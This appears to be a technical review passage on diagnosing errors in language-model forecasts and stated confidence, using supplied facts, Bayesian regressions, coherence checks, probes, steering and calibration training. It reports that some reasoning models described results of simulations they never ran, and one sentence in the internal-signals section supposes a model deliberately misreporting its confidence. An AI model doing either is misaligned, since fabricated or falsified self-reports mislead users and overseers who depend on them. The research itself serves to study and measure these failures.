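The simplest way to find out whether a model lacks a fact is to supply it and ask again. Model B had only part of each case file. With the full file, it could assign each question the 75% or 25% probability that the file supports, and its Brier score would fall from 0.2275 to 0.1875. Model C already had the full file, so supplying it again should leave its score at 0.2275.

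The reverse test puts every relevant fact into the question, so missing knowledge can't explain an error. If those facts include the prior and the likelihoods, the evaluator can calculate the correct probability with Bayes' theorem and measure the model's error without waiting for an outcome.

### Supplying facts without the answer

To run the supplied-facts test, an evaluator can:

1. Pick a set of questions, including some that the model already answers well.
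2. Collect facts that bear on each question and that the original prompt left out.
3. Ask each question several times with the original prompt and several times with the facts added.
4. Compare the average Brier scores question by question.

The test needs a fair number of questions. With Model B's probabilities and 100 questions, the gain of 0.04 would be only about twice its standard error, so a test with fewer questions could easily miss it.

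Choosing the facts is harder, because someone who knows that a merger failed will look for facts that explain the failure, and almost any forecaster who reads those facts will lower the probability that the deal closes. It is fairer to write a checklist in advance, covering things like termination rights and large shareholders, and apply it to every deal, including the ones that closed. The facts must also predate the forecast.

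The added text also has to leave out the inference. It can include the fact that the buyer can walk away if payouts exceed the cap, but not the conclusion that the buyer will probably walk away. If it includes the conclusion, Model C will improve as well, and the evaluator will wrongly decide that Model C lacked knowledge.

In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over this. Their questions show a molecule or reaction and ask which of four visible features best explains an observed effect. For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the features in each picture without seeing the right answer, using a template that banned comparative words such as "stronger" and "dominant". A chemist who also did not know the answers checked all 440 descriptions and revised 19, and a second chemist revised three more. The researchers supplied the chemical knowledge as one short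 statement per answer option, all equally detailed and none ranked above another.

The test also needs controls:

- The original prompt again. Some wrong answers are bad luck, and a second attempt will fix them without any help.
- Questions that the model got right. If the added facts spoil those answers, they are distracting or misleading the model.
- Neutral text of similar length. Any extra material may move a forecast.

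*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which tests how misleading articles affect forecasts, shows how much these controls can matter. When a small Qwen model forecast the same questions twice with different random seeds, its probabilities moved by 6 percentage points on average and 12% of its forecasts flipped. The study also adds five balanced articles per question as a placebo and subtracts their effect from the effect of the misleading ones.

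### What supplied facts repaired in chemistry

Before the test, a chemist had read the reasoning behind each wrong answer from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B and sorted the errors into three types. The model had misread the structure, lacked the relevant chemistry, or known both and picked the wrong feature as the main cause. Chen, Baker and colleagues then asked those questions again under four conditions. The percentages are the shares that the model now got right:

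| Model and original error | Questions | Same prompt | Structure described | Chemistry supplied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, misread structure | 10 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4, lacked chemistry | 30 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4, picked wrong feature | 100 | 14.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, misread structure | 60 | 15.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
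| Qwen3-VL-8B, lacked chemistry | 90 | 13.3% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, picked wrong feature | 150 | 12.0% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

Each kind of help mostly fixed the errors it was meant to fix. On 100 control questions, accuracy with help stayed within one point of accuracy on an unaided rerun. The rerun is also needed to measure the effect of supplying the chemistry, because GPT-5.4 fixed 70% of its knowledge gaps with the chemistry but 16.7% without any help.

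The errors in picking the main feature seem to come from Model C. For GPT-5.4, full help turned 10 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong compared with the rerun, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chemist who reviewed those 100 errors found that the model often chose an explanation that is common in chemistry over an unusual one that the picture supported.

But the test rules out missing knowledge only for the facts it supplied, and its statements deliberately left out anything that ranked the options. A specialist who tried the same 100 questions without the source papers got 60 right, and three-quarters of the ones he missed were outside his field. If familiarity with a field helps people choose the main feature, some of GPT-5.4's remaining errors may also come from missing knowledge, such as how strong each effect usually is in that kind of compound.

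ChemExplain also counts right answers and does not score probabilities. A model that raised its probability for the right option from 10% to 45% but still preferred another would get no credit, while a move from 49% to 51% could count as a full correction. An evaluator diagnosing probability errors would ask for a probability on every option under each condition and compare Brier scores.

### When added facts don't help

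A model that doesn't improve when given one kind of help may have both faults. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) gave models complete lists of the relevant facts, prompts to reason step by step, or both. Either one alone helped little, but together they helped substantially more. An evaluator who tried only one would have blamed the fault it didn't address and missed the other. It is therefore worth testing all four combinations: neither, facts only, reasoning prompts only, and both.

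The model may also ignore what it reads. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) supplies models with facts that contradict what they remember. Between 7.9% and 14.6% of attempts went wrong because the reasoning left out a required fact. Some models also used every supplied fact and still reached the wrong answer. Only this second kind of error clearly shows a failure to combine facts, so the evaluator should check whether the model used the facts.

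In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe to detect whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. It scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. When a model used the wrong source, its error rate rose by as much as 70%, though using the right source did not guarantee a correct answer. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and the answers were names, so the probe might do worse on a forecast that mixes many sources.

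Removing facts is a simpler check that works on any model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) dropped one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 forecasting questions. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points. Model C, which based its forecasts on one weak clue, would barely change them if someone removed everything else in the file. But removing an article may have no effect because another article repeats the same facts, so the evaluator should remove all the copies of a fact together.

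### Forecasts with more or less evidence

Studies that vary the evidence available for real forecasts have mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* compared a model's forecasts with and without searches it directed itself. Searching lowered the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 in one comparison and from 0.103 to 0.075 in another. Missing knowledge must have caused much of the original loss, because only the model's access to information changed. The gain was larger with a search tool that answered the model's queries directly than with one that returned whole web pages, so a model that fails to improve with search may just have a poor tool.

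*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news improved some forecasts and made others worse. It attributes the failures partly to models anchoring on rumours or giving recent events too much weight. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), small DeepSeek R1 models received either the latest news item on a question or the whole sequence so far. The full sequence brought no consistent improvement and often made the models less likely to move in the same direction as human forecasters. The models seemed to treat old and new items as equally important.

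When more facts make a forecast worse, missing knowledge can't be the whole problem. The facts may be misleading, or the model may weigh them badly, and a single outcome isn't enough to tell which. To measure how a model weighs evidence, the evaluator needs questions where the correct weight is known.

### Putting every fact in the question

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the correct odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

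logit(correct probability) = logit(prior) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The evaluator writes questions that state both quantities, collects the model's answers and fits a regression:

logit(stated probability) = c + a × logit(prior) + b × ln(likelihood ratio)

A perfect reasoner has slopes a and b of 1 and an offset c of 0. The economist David Grether used separate weights like these in 1980 to study how people revise their beliefs.

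Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. With a prior of 80%, the odds go from 4 to 16, so the correct probability is 94%. With a prior of 20%, the odds go from 1/4 to 1, and the correct probability is 50%. Different slopes produce different answers:

| Slope on prior | Slope on evidence | Answer with an 80% prior | Answer with a 20% prior | Likely fault |
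|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% | 50% | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | 89% | 67% | Neglects the prior |
| 1 | 0.5 | 89% | 33% | Neglects the evidence |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 50% | Mapping fault or over-cautious inference |

One question is not enough to distinguish a model that neglects the prior from one that neglects the evidence, since both give 89% when the prior is 80%. The evaluator should vary the prior and the likelihood ratio independently, using several values of each, and repeat the same numbers in different stories. The prompt should ask for decimals, because an answer rounded to 100% has infinite log odds.

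A shrunken slope on the prior but not on the evidence suggests faulty inference. A model combines the prior with the evidence before it turns its judgement into a number, so a fault in that conversion would shrink both slopes. Base-rate neglect, which a recalibration map can hide, would appear here as a prior slope near 0.

Equal shrinkage is ambiguous. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 could come from applying temperature scaling with T = 2 to perfect answers, or from a model that gives every figure in the question too little weight. One way to tell these apart is to ask for the same probability in a question that needs no inference, such as the chance of drawing a winning ticket from a box with 16 winners and one loser. If a model answers 94% for the box but 80% for the equivalent Bayesian problem, it can state the right number, so the error is probably in the inference.

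Readers should check how each study defines its slopes before comparing published values. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a study of people, applies one weight to the prior and another to a probability that already includes the prior, so the prior counts twice when both weights equal 1.

### How models weigh priors and evidence

*Represented but misread* (2026) told models how common a category was and asked them to classify texts. Base models, which had not been trained as assistants, moved their log odds in the right direction but by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. Models with further training reacted more strongly to both the base rate and the texts. The weight on the base rate, relative to the spread of each model's judgements, rose in most cases but not all. An evaluator who looked only at the response to the base rate (the prior slope) would therefore overstate the improvement.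 The figures for base models are rough because those models put only about half of their probability on the two permitted answers.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) isolates how much weight a model gives the prior in medical cases. It keeps the patient's current record fixed, varies the supplied prior risk from 10% to 90%, and measures how far the prediction moves for each 10-point rise. The design is sound, but the measure is hard to interpret because the correct movement depends on the evidence. If the record is nine times as likely for patients who go on to have the outcome as for those who don't, raising the prior from 10% to 50% should raise the prediction from 50% to 90%, but raising the prior from 50% to 90% should add only about 9 points more. If both were measured in log odds, the prediction should move by the same amount as the prior,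 a slope of 1, whatever the evidence.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, judged each model's belief updates against its own probabilities. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". The researchers calculated a likelihood ratio from the probability the model gave this evidence for each author, then checked whether the odds between the authors changed by the same factor after the model read the evidence.

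Across 6,460 such comparisons, all the models updated too little. Among the ten tabulated models, the slope ranged from 0.295 to 0.482, and 64% to 76% of the updates went in the right direction. Larger models did better, but the largest had under 15 billion parameters, and none had any training beyond text prediction.

These slopes don't separate faulty inference from a mapping fault. Subtracting the model's prior log odds from its final log odds assumes a prior slope of 1, so the result can't show whether both slopes shrank together. Noise in the measured likelihood ratios would also shrink the slope. If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the true values, a perfect reasoner's slope would appear to be 0.75. Stating the likelihood ratio in the question avoids this noise.

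In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how models weigh old evidence against new, using a ratio that doesn't change if a model shrinks all its estimates toward 50% by the same factor. They gave nine open-weight models some tosses of a coin, followed by 16 new tosses, and regressed each model's estimate on the share of heads in the old tosses and in the new ones. Dividing the old slope by the new one and multiplying by 16 gives the number of new tosses the old evidence is worth to the model. For 64 old tosses, a Bayesian who starts with every bias equally likely has slopes of 0.78 and 0.195, so the old evidence is worth 64 new tosses. A model that reasons perfectly but halves every movement away from 50% has slopes of 0.39 and 0.0975, which also gives 64.

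The models rarely got 64. They treated the old evidence as worth between 20 and 53 tosses when they read the full sequence of heads and tails, and between 9 and 151 when they read only the totals. Both formats contain the same information about the coin, and a uniform compression can't explain the difference, so the models must have weighed the evidence wrongly. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, they treated the old evidence as worth between 58 and 67 tosses in both formats.

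*From Prompts to Posteriors*, which reported that reasoning brings models close to the correct probabilities, also tested them on calculations too hard to do by hand. The test used eight invented classes of protein with random properties, so the models could not have memorised anything, and it supplied a prior and the full rules for six laboratory experiments. Without reasoning, the models placed over 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian who chose its own experiments. In a harder version with no exact formula, models that could reason set the problem up correctly but then reported the results of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly closed the gap once it could execute Python code. Its inference had failed at the arithmetic, so neither extra facts nor recalibration would have been the right fix.

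Comparing a model's answers with exact probabilities can also show which evidence it neglects. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked the older Llama 3.1 70B what cards its poker opponent held and compared 1,084 answers with two sets of correct probabilities. One set used only the visible cards, and the other also used the opponent's bets. The answers were slightly closer to the set that ignored the bets, which suggests that the model gave the bets too little weight.

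Classic textbook questions are less useful for this purpose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models ten questions that psychologists had used to expose errors in people's beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. Such questions are also widely published, so a model may have memorized the answers. Questions with new numbers and invented settings are a better test.

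### Using the model's own prior

Nobody knows the correct prior or likelihood ratio for most real events, but an evaluator can ask the model for its own estimates. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's stated probability after it is given the evidence with the one calculated from its earlier answers using Bayes' theorem. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) also measures inconsistencies among a model's own probabilities.

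For example, a model might give a merger a 30% chance of failing and estimate that regulators open long investigations into 60% of mergers that fail and 20% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so news of a long investigation should raise the odds of failure from 3/7 to 9/7, which is a probability of 56%. If the model gives 75% when the news is added to its prompt, its estimates are inconsistent.

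The mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong. The model may have overreacted to the news, or 75% may be reasonable and the 60% and 20% may be badly chosen. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that when a model was asked directly for the log of a likelihood ratio, its answers were too large and often had the wrong sign. Asking the model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence was under each outcome worked better.

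A related check uses evidence the model hasn't seen yet. Its current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease and a 40% chance of testing positive. If it would give the disease a 60% chance after a positive test and 10% after a negative one, the average is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, which matches its current probability. If it would instead give 20% after a negative test, the average is 36%, so at least one of its answers must be wrong. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a check of this kind to models' diagnostic beliefs.

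### Coherence checks

Coherence means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. Checking it requires no outcomes and no correct answers. Suppose a model says 70% when asked whether a merger will close and, in another session, 45% when asked whether it will fail to close. The two add up to 115%. Taking half of the excess from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%, and this lowers the summed squared error whatever happens:

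| Outcome | Error at 70% and 45% | Error at 62.5% and 37.5% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes | 0.09 + 0.2025 = 0.2925 | 0.28125 | 0.01125 |
| Doesn't close | 0.49 + 0.3025 = 0.7925 | 0.78125 | 0.01125 |

The reduction is always half the square of the excess, here 0.15²/2. The size of the correction depends on the scoring rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives a version for the logarithmic score that averages the log odds of 70% and of the 55% implied by the other answer. The result is 62.8%, which improves the summed logarithmic score by 0.024 whichever outcome occurs.

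The same inconsistency would let a bettor win money from the model for certain. The bettor could sell the model two contracts, one for $0.70 that pays $1 if the merger closes and one for $0.45 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.15 and pays out $1 either way. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* looked for Dutch books in forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of future events. It tested three rules, with ten sets of questions for each:

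- The probabilities of a complete set of exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%.
- A film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When each question had its own chat, the violation rate was above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers, but their separate answers did not come from one consistent set of probabilities.

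A violation rate can exaggerate the problem because it counts small violations along with large ones. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In the merger example, that is $0.15 on $2 of contracts, or 0.075. This equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, which is to move each by 7.5 percentage points.

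The researchers asked 15 models about the next day's return for 100 combinations of stock and date, with 14 related questions each. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, including one about a phone battery at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the model's incoherence almost disappeared.

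### Why coherence is weak evidence of good inference

Models A, B and C could all pass the check on yes-or-no questions. Model A would pass if it gave 5% to the opposite of every outcome it gives 95%, even though its probabilities would still be much too extreme. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A model that sees both questions in one conversation can also pass by subtracting its first answer from 100%, without reasoning about the event again.

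More coherent models tended to be more accurate in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied about a hundredfold, so making a model's forecasts coherent may do little for their accuracy.

Incoherence isn't proof of faulty inference either, because a mapping fault can cause it. Suppose a model correctly judges that three possible outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but halves the log odds of each when it writes them down. It states about 55%, 40% and 25%, which add up to 120%. On a yes-or-no question, the same fault would turn 60% and 40% into 55% and 45%, so checking that the probabilities add up to 100% would miss it.

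Noise can also make answers look incoherent. If a model's answers about an event and its opposite each vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their sum will miss 100% by more than 7 points about a third of the time, even if their averages sum to exactly 100%. Adjusting each pair to sum to 100% would lower its summed squared error by 0.0025 on average, entirely by removing noise. The evaluator should therefore repeat each question and average the answers before checking them. For GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts and that averaging helped only a little, so most of its incoherence was systematic.

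## Comparing the stated probability with the model's internal signals

The tests so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator with access to the model's activations or token probabilities can also check them for useful information about its chance of being right that the stated probability leaves out and recalibration can't recover.

### Four signals on the same questions

The comparison sets stated confidence against three other signals:

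- Token probability is the probability the model assigned to its answer as it wrote it. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen option. It is harder to interpret for free text, because a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer.
- Answer agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the one under test.
- A probe's output is its estimate, from the model's activations, of the chance that the answer is right.

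To run the test, an evaluator can:

1. Split the questions into training, tuning and test sets, keeping each topic within one set.
2. Have the model answer each question once and keep that answer fixed, so that all four signals predict the same outcome.
3. Record the stated confidence and token probability, and sample at least ten more answers to measure agreement.
4. Train the probe on the training set and choose its layer on the tuning set.
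5. Fit a recalibration map for each signal on the tuning set.
6. Compare AUROC, Brier score and calibration error on the test set.

AUROC is the most important of these measures, because recalibration can fix the calibration of any signal:

| Stated confidence | Best internal signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts poorly | Sorts well | The model loses information when it reports its confidence |
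| Sorts well but is badly calibrated | Sorts about as well | A mapping fault that recalibration can repair |
| Sorts poorly | Sorts poorly | Missing knowledge or faulty inference that leaves no readable trace |
| Sorts well | Sorts worse | The request for a number prompted a useful second look, or the internal signal is a poor one |

The pattern in the top row also fits a model that misreports its confidence on purpose.

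A model's stated confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than agreement among its answers does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on 100 trivia questions. Agreement with three further answers had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, and combining the two signals brought no reliable gain. These figures are rough, since the models made only nine and eight errors and three comparisons allow only four levels of agreement. Apple's on-device model showed the opposite pattern, so an evaluator can't assume that either signal is better.

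Some of the loss may come from rounding. A model might write 0.9 after every answer, but give the digit 9 a probability of 95% in one case and 55% in another, with the rest on the digit 6. The weighted averages are 0.885 and 0.765, which separate two cases that look identical in the text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses a continuous value like this instead of the written number. If the continuous value sorts answers much better, the model is losing information when it writes the number.

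### Training a probe, and testing whether the model uses what it finds

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Call this list h. A typical probe is a logistic regression on h:

probability that the answer is right = σ(w · h + b)

The evaluator fits the weights w and the offset b on answers already marked right or wrong, and leaves the model unchanged. A penalty on large weights is important because, if h has more numbers than there are training questions, a linear rule can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels is a useful check, because its AUROC on the test set should then fall to about 0.5.

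The probe also has an advantage over the model, because it was trained on hundreds or thousands of marked answers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it.

Steering tests whether the model uses a particular direction in its activations. The evaluator subtracts the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases to get a direction v. While the model generates its response, the evaluator adds αv to the activation h, where α sets the strength. If the stated confidence rises when α is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction has a causal effect on stated confidence. This doesn't show that the direction distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Steering could raise every stated confidence by the same amount, which would leave the AUROC unchanged.

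### The case for a readout failure

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but don't report it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on four sets of questions, from maths to trivia. They measured how often each model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, then trained a probe to predict that success rate from the activations at the end of the prompt. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated in response to a separate prompt.

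For Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in success rates and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on held-out questions. On the accuracy probe's scale, right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed, this gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91.

The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine similarity of their weights stayed below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random sets. But probes with perpendicular directions can still give related outputs. If two activations usually rise together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will have strongly correlated outputs despite a cosine similarity of 0, so comparing AUROCs is a more direct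 test.

Steering showed that the confidence direction affects the confidence the models state. Adding it raised Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Miao and Ungar then steered each model by a different amount on each question, to bring its stated confidence closer to the success rate that the accuracy probe predicted. Expected calibration error on the maths problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

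The improvement is real but weaker evidence for a readout failure than it looks. Steering made the models state roughly what the probe predicted, and an evaluator could have used the probe's predictions directly. Calibration error would also have fallen to about zero if each model had stated its average accuracy every time. The average squared gap between confidence and success rate fell as well, from 0.159 to 0.021 for Mistral. Unlike calibration error, that measure rewards giving higher confidence to questions the model is more likely to get right. But the comparison doesn't include a constant forecast, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from such sorting.

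*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence ratings. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers that the models had rated highly, replaced each one with the true answer, and asked for the rating again. Focusing on cases where the rating then fell sharply, they traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

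Because it seemed odd that a true answer should lower confidence, the researchers tried other replacements on Qwen. The true answer reduced its preference for high numbers by 8.5 units, a plausible wrong answer by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.7. The connections seem to raise confidence in whatever the model has just said, whether or not it is true. They also differ from the connections that retrieve the fact, sharing only three of the ten most important components. These results support the idea that the stated number comes largely from a process that ignores correctness.

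The interventions to reduce overconfidence are harder to interpret. Replacing the activations of ten components in Llama with fixed averages cut calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018 and lowered the Brier score to 0.161. But a model that is right 20% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.16 by stating 20% for every answer, and Llama's scores are consistent with an accuracy of about 20%. The intervention may therefore have removed most of the differences in stated probability between answers along with the overconfidence. Gentler steering gave a slightly better Brier score of 0.146, so the model probably still gave correct answers somewhat higher probabilities than wrong ones. Ordinary Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than either intervention in all four comparisons.

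### When the internal signal is weak too

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared several signals on the same 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options. To state its confidence, each model looked at its own answer and chose one of ten probability ranges. The researchers used a separate 1,000 questions for recalibration, with isotonic regression for stated confidence and temperature scaling for token probabilities:

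| Model | ECE of stated confidence, before and after | ECE of token probability, before and after | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241, 0.018 | 0.388, 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266, 0.001 | 0.257, 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159, 0.032 | 0.242, 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187, 0.005 | 0.290, 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

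After recalibration, in all four models, stated confidence had lower calibration error but token probability had higher AUROC. As in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, choosing by calibration error alone would select the signal that is worse at finding errors.

The AUROCs support part of the readout argument, since the models' token probabilities contained information that their stated confidence lacked. But most of the sorting problem remains, because switching from stated confidence to token probability closes only about a fifth of the gap to a perfect AUROC for Gemma and 44% of it for GPT-4o.

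A probe did no better on Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues trained it on activations from just before the model answered, and its AUROC for predicting correctness was only 0.59 at the best layer. Probes at the same position explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token probability. The probes therefore found a lot of information about how confident Gemma would be, but little about whether it would be right. A larger training set or a non-linear probe might find more about correctness.

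Gemma's behaviour fits this result. When the researchers allowed it to skip questions, it skipped 66.5% of them if steered towards low confidence and 7% if steered towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the low-confidence condition and 53.7% in the high-confidence one. Skipping so many more questions therefore raised accuracy by less than six percentage points, as one would expect if the signal affects behaviour strongly but separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

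Part of the disagreement with Miao and Ungar may come from what each probe had to predict. A success rate over 50 attempts is less noisy than a single right or wrong answer. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 70% and half have a rate of 30%. A probe that perfectly predicts those rates explains all their variance, but its AUROC for single answers is only 0.70, because the model sometimes misses easy questions and gets hard ones right. The type of question also matters, because a maths problem often looks hard, while an obscure question about who won an award gives fewer clues about whether the model knows the right name.

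### Confidence that tracks consistency

A false memory can also look the same as a true one in the model's internal signals. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. They adjusted each model slightly while training a probe on its final activations. Before training, stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on held-out topics.

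Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned to predict. They compared accuracy, meaning the probability a model gives to the right option, with consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities)/ln(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all of it. A model that gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

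On medical topics absent from training, the predictions of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was much lower.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence again tracked consistency. Across all the datasets, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the test questions became less like the training questions.

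Consistency is still useful, because a model that knows a subject usually gives the same answer for a good reason. But like answer agreement, it misses errors the model makes every time. If such an error comes from a false memory, changing how the model reports its confidence won't help.

### A probe may only learn which questions are hard

On arithmetic, the models may have learned how well they do on each type of problem. A person could learn this from a list of a model's past results, without access to its activations. A probe can similarly rely on recognising only the subject of a question. It would then resemble the earlier model that stated each topic's base rate, which sorted well overall but not within either topic.

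A probe that reads the activations before the model answers, as Miao and Ungar's did, gives every attempt at the same question the same score. It may be good at predicting whether the model can solve a problem, but it can't distinguish right attempts at that problem from wrong ones, so its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5.

A few controls can show how much of a probe's success comes from difficulty:

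- Train a second classifier on the text of the questions, without the model's activations. If it has the same AUROC, the probe has not shown that the model contains any special information about its own errors.
- Test on subjects that are absent from the training set, and compute AUROC within each subject.
- Sample many answers to the same question, and check whether a probe that reads the activations after each answer gives higher values to the right ones.
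- Train a probe on a different model's activations to predict the first model's errors. If it works equally well, both probes are probably picking up difficulty.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for difficulty by using two versions of each chain of arithmetic steps, one of which contained a wrong answer to an earlier step. In all five model set-ups, a probe told the versions apart with an AUROC above 0.98. It still scored above 0.91 on types of error missing from its training data, so it had probably learned something more general than the look of one kind of mistake.

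The same probes could not predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. This test is less precise, since most of the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, which left few right answers to spoil. Goel and colleagues also trained the probes to detect the planted error, and a probe trained on final answers might do better. Still, a probe can detect an error in the prompt almost perfectly and be useless as a measure of confidence in the answer.

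### Training models to state better confidence

Training can target the stated probability directly. One method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 20% scores −0.04. The penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward.

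This works only if the model tries different numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. They prove that how often a model chooses a number limits the strength of the learning signal for that number. If a model states 20% in only one of a hundred answers, training changes that rate very slowly, even when 20% would earn a much better reward.

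Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 40% of the attempts succeed, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one gets 20%. Each target value appears equally often in the training data. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it does not copy its own mistakes.

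Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions. C3RL is another of the reinforcement-learning methods they compared:

| Training | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
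| C3RL | 0.684 | 0.281 | 0.622 | 0.480 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
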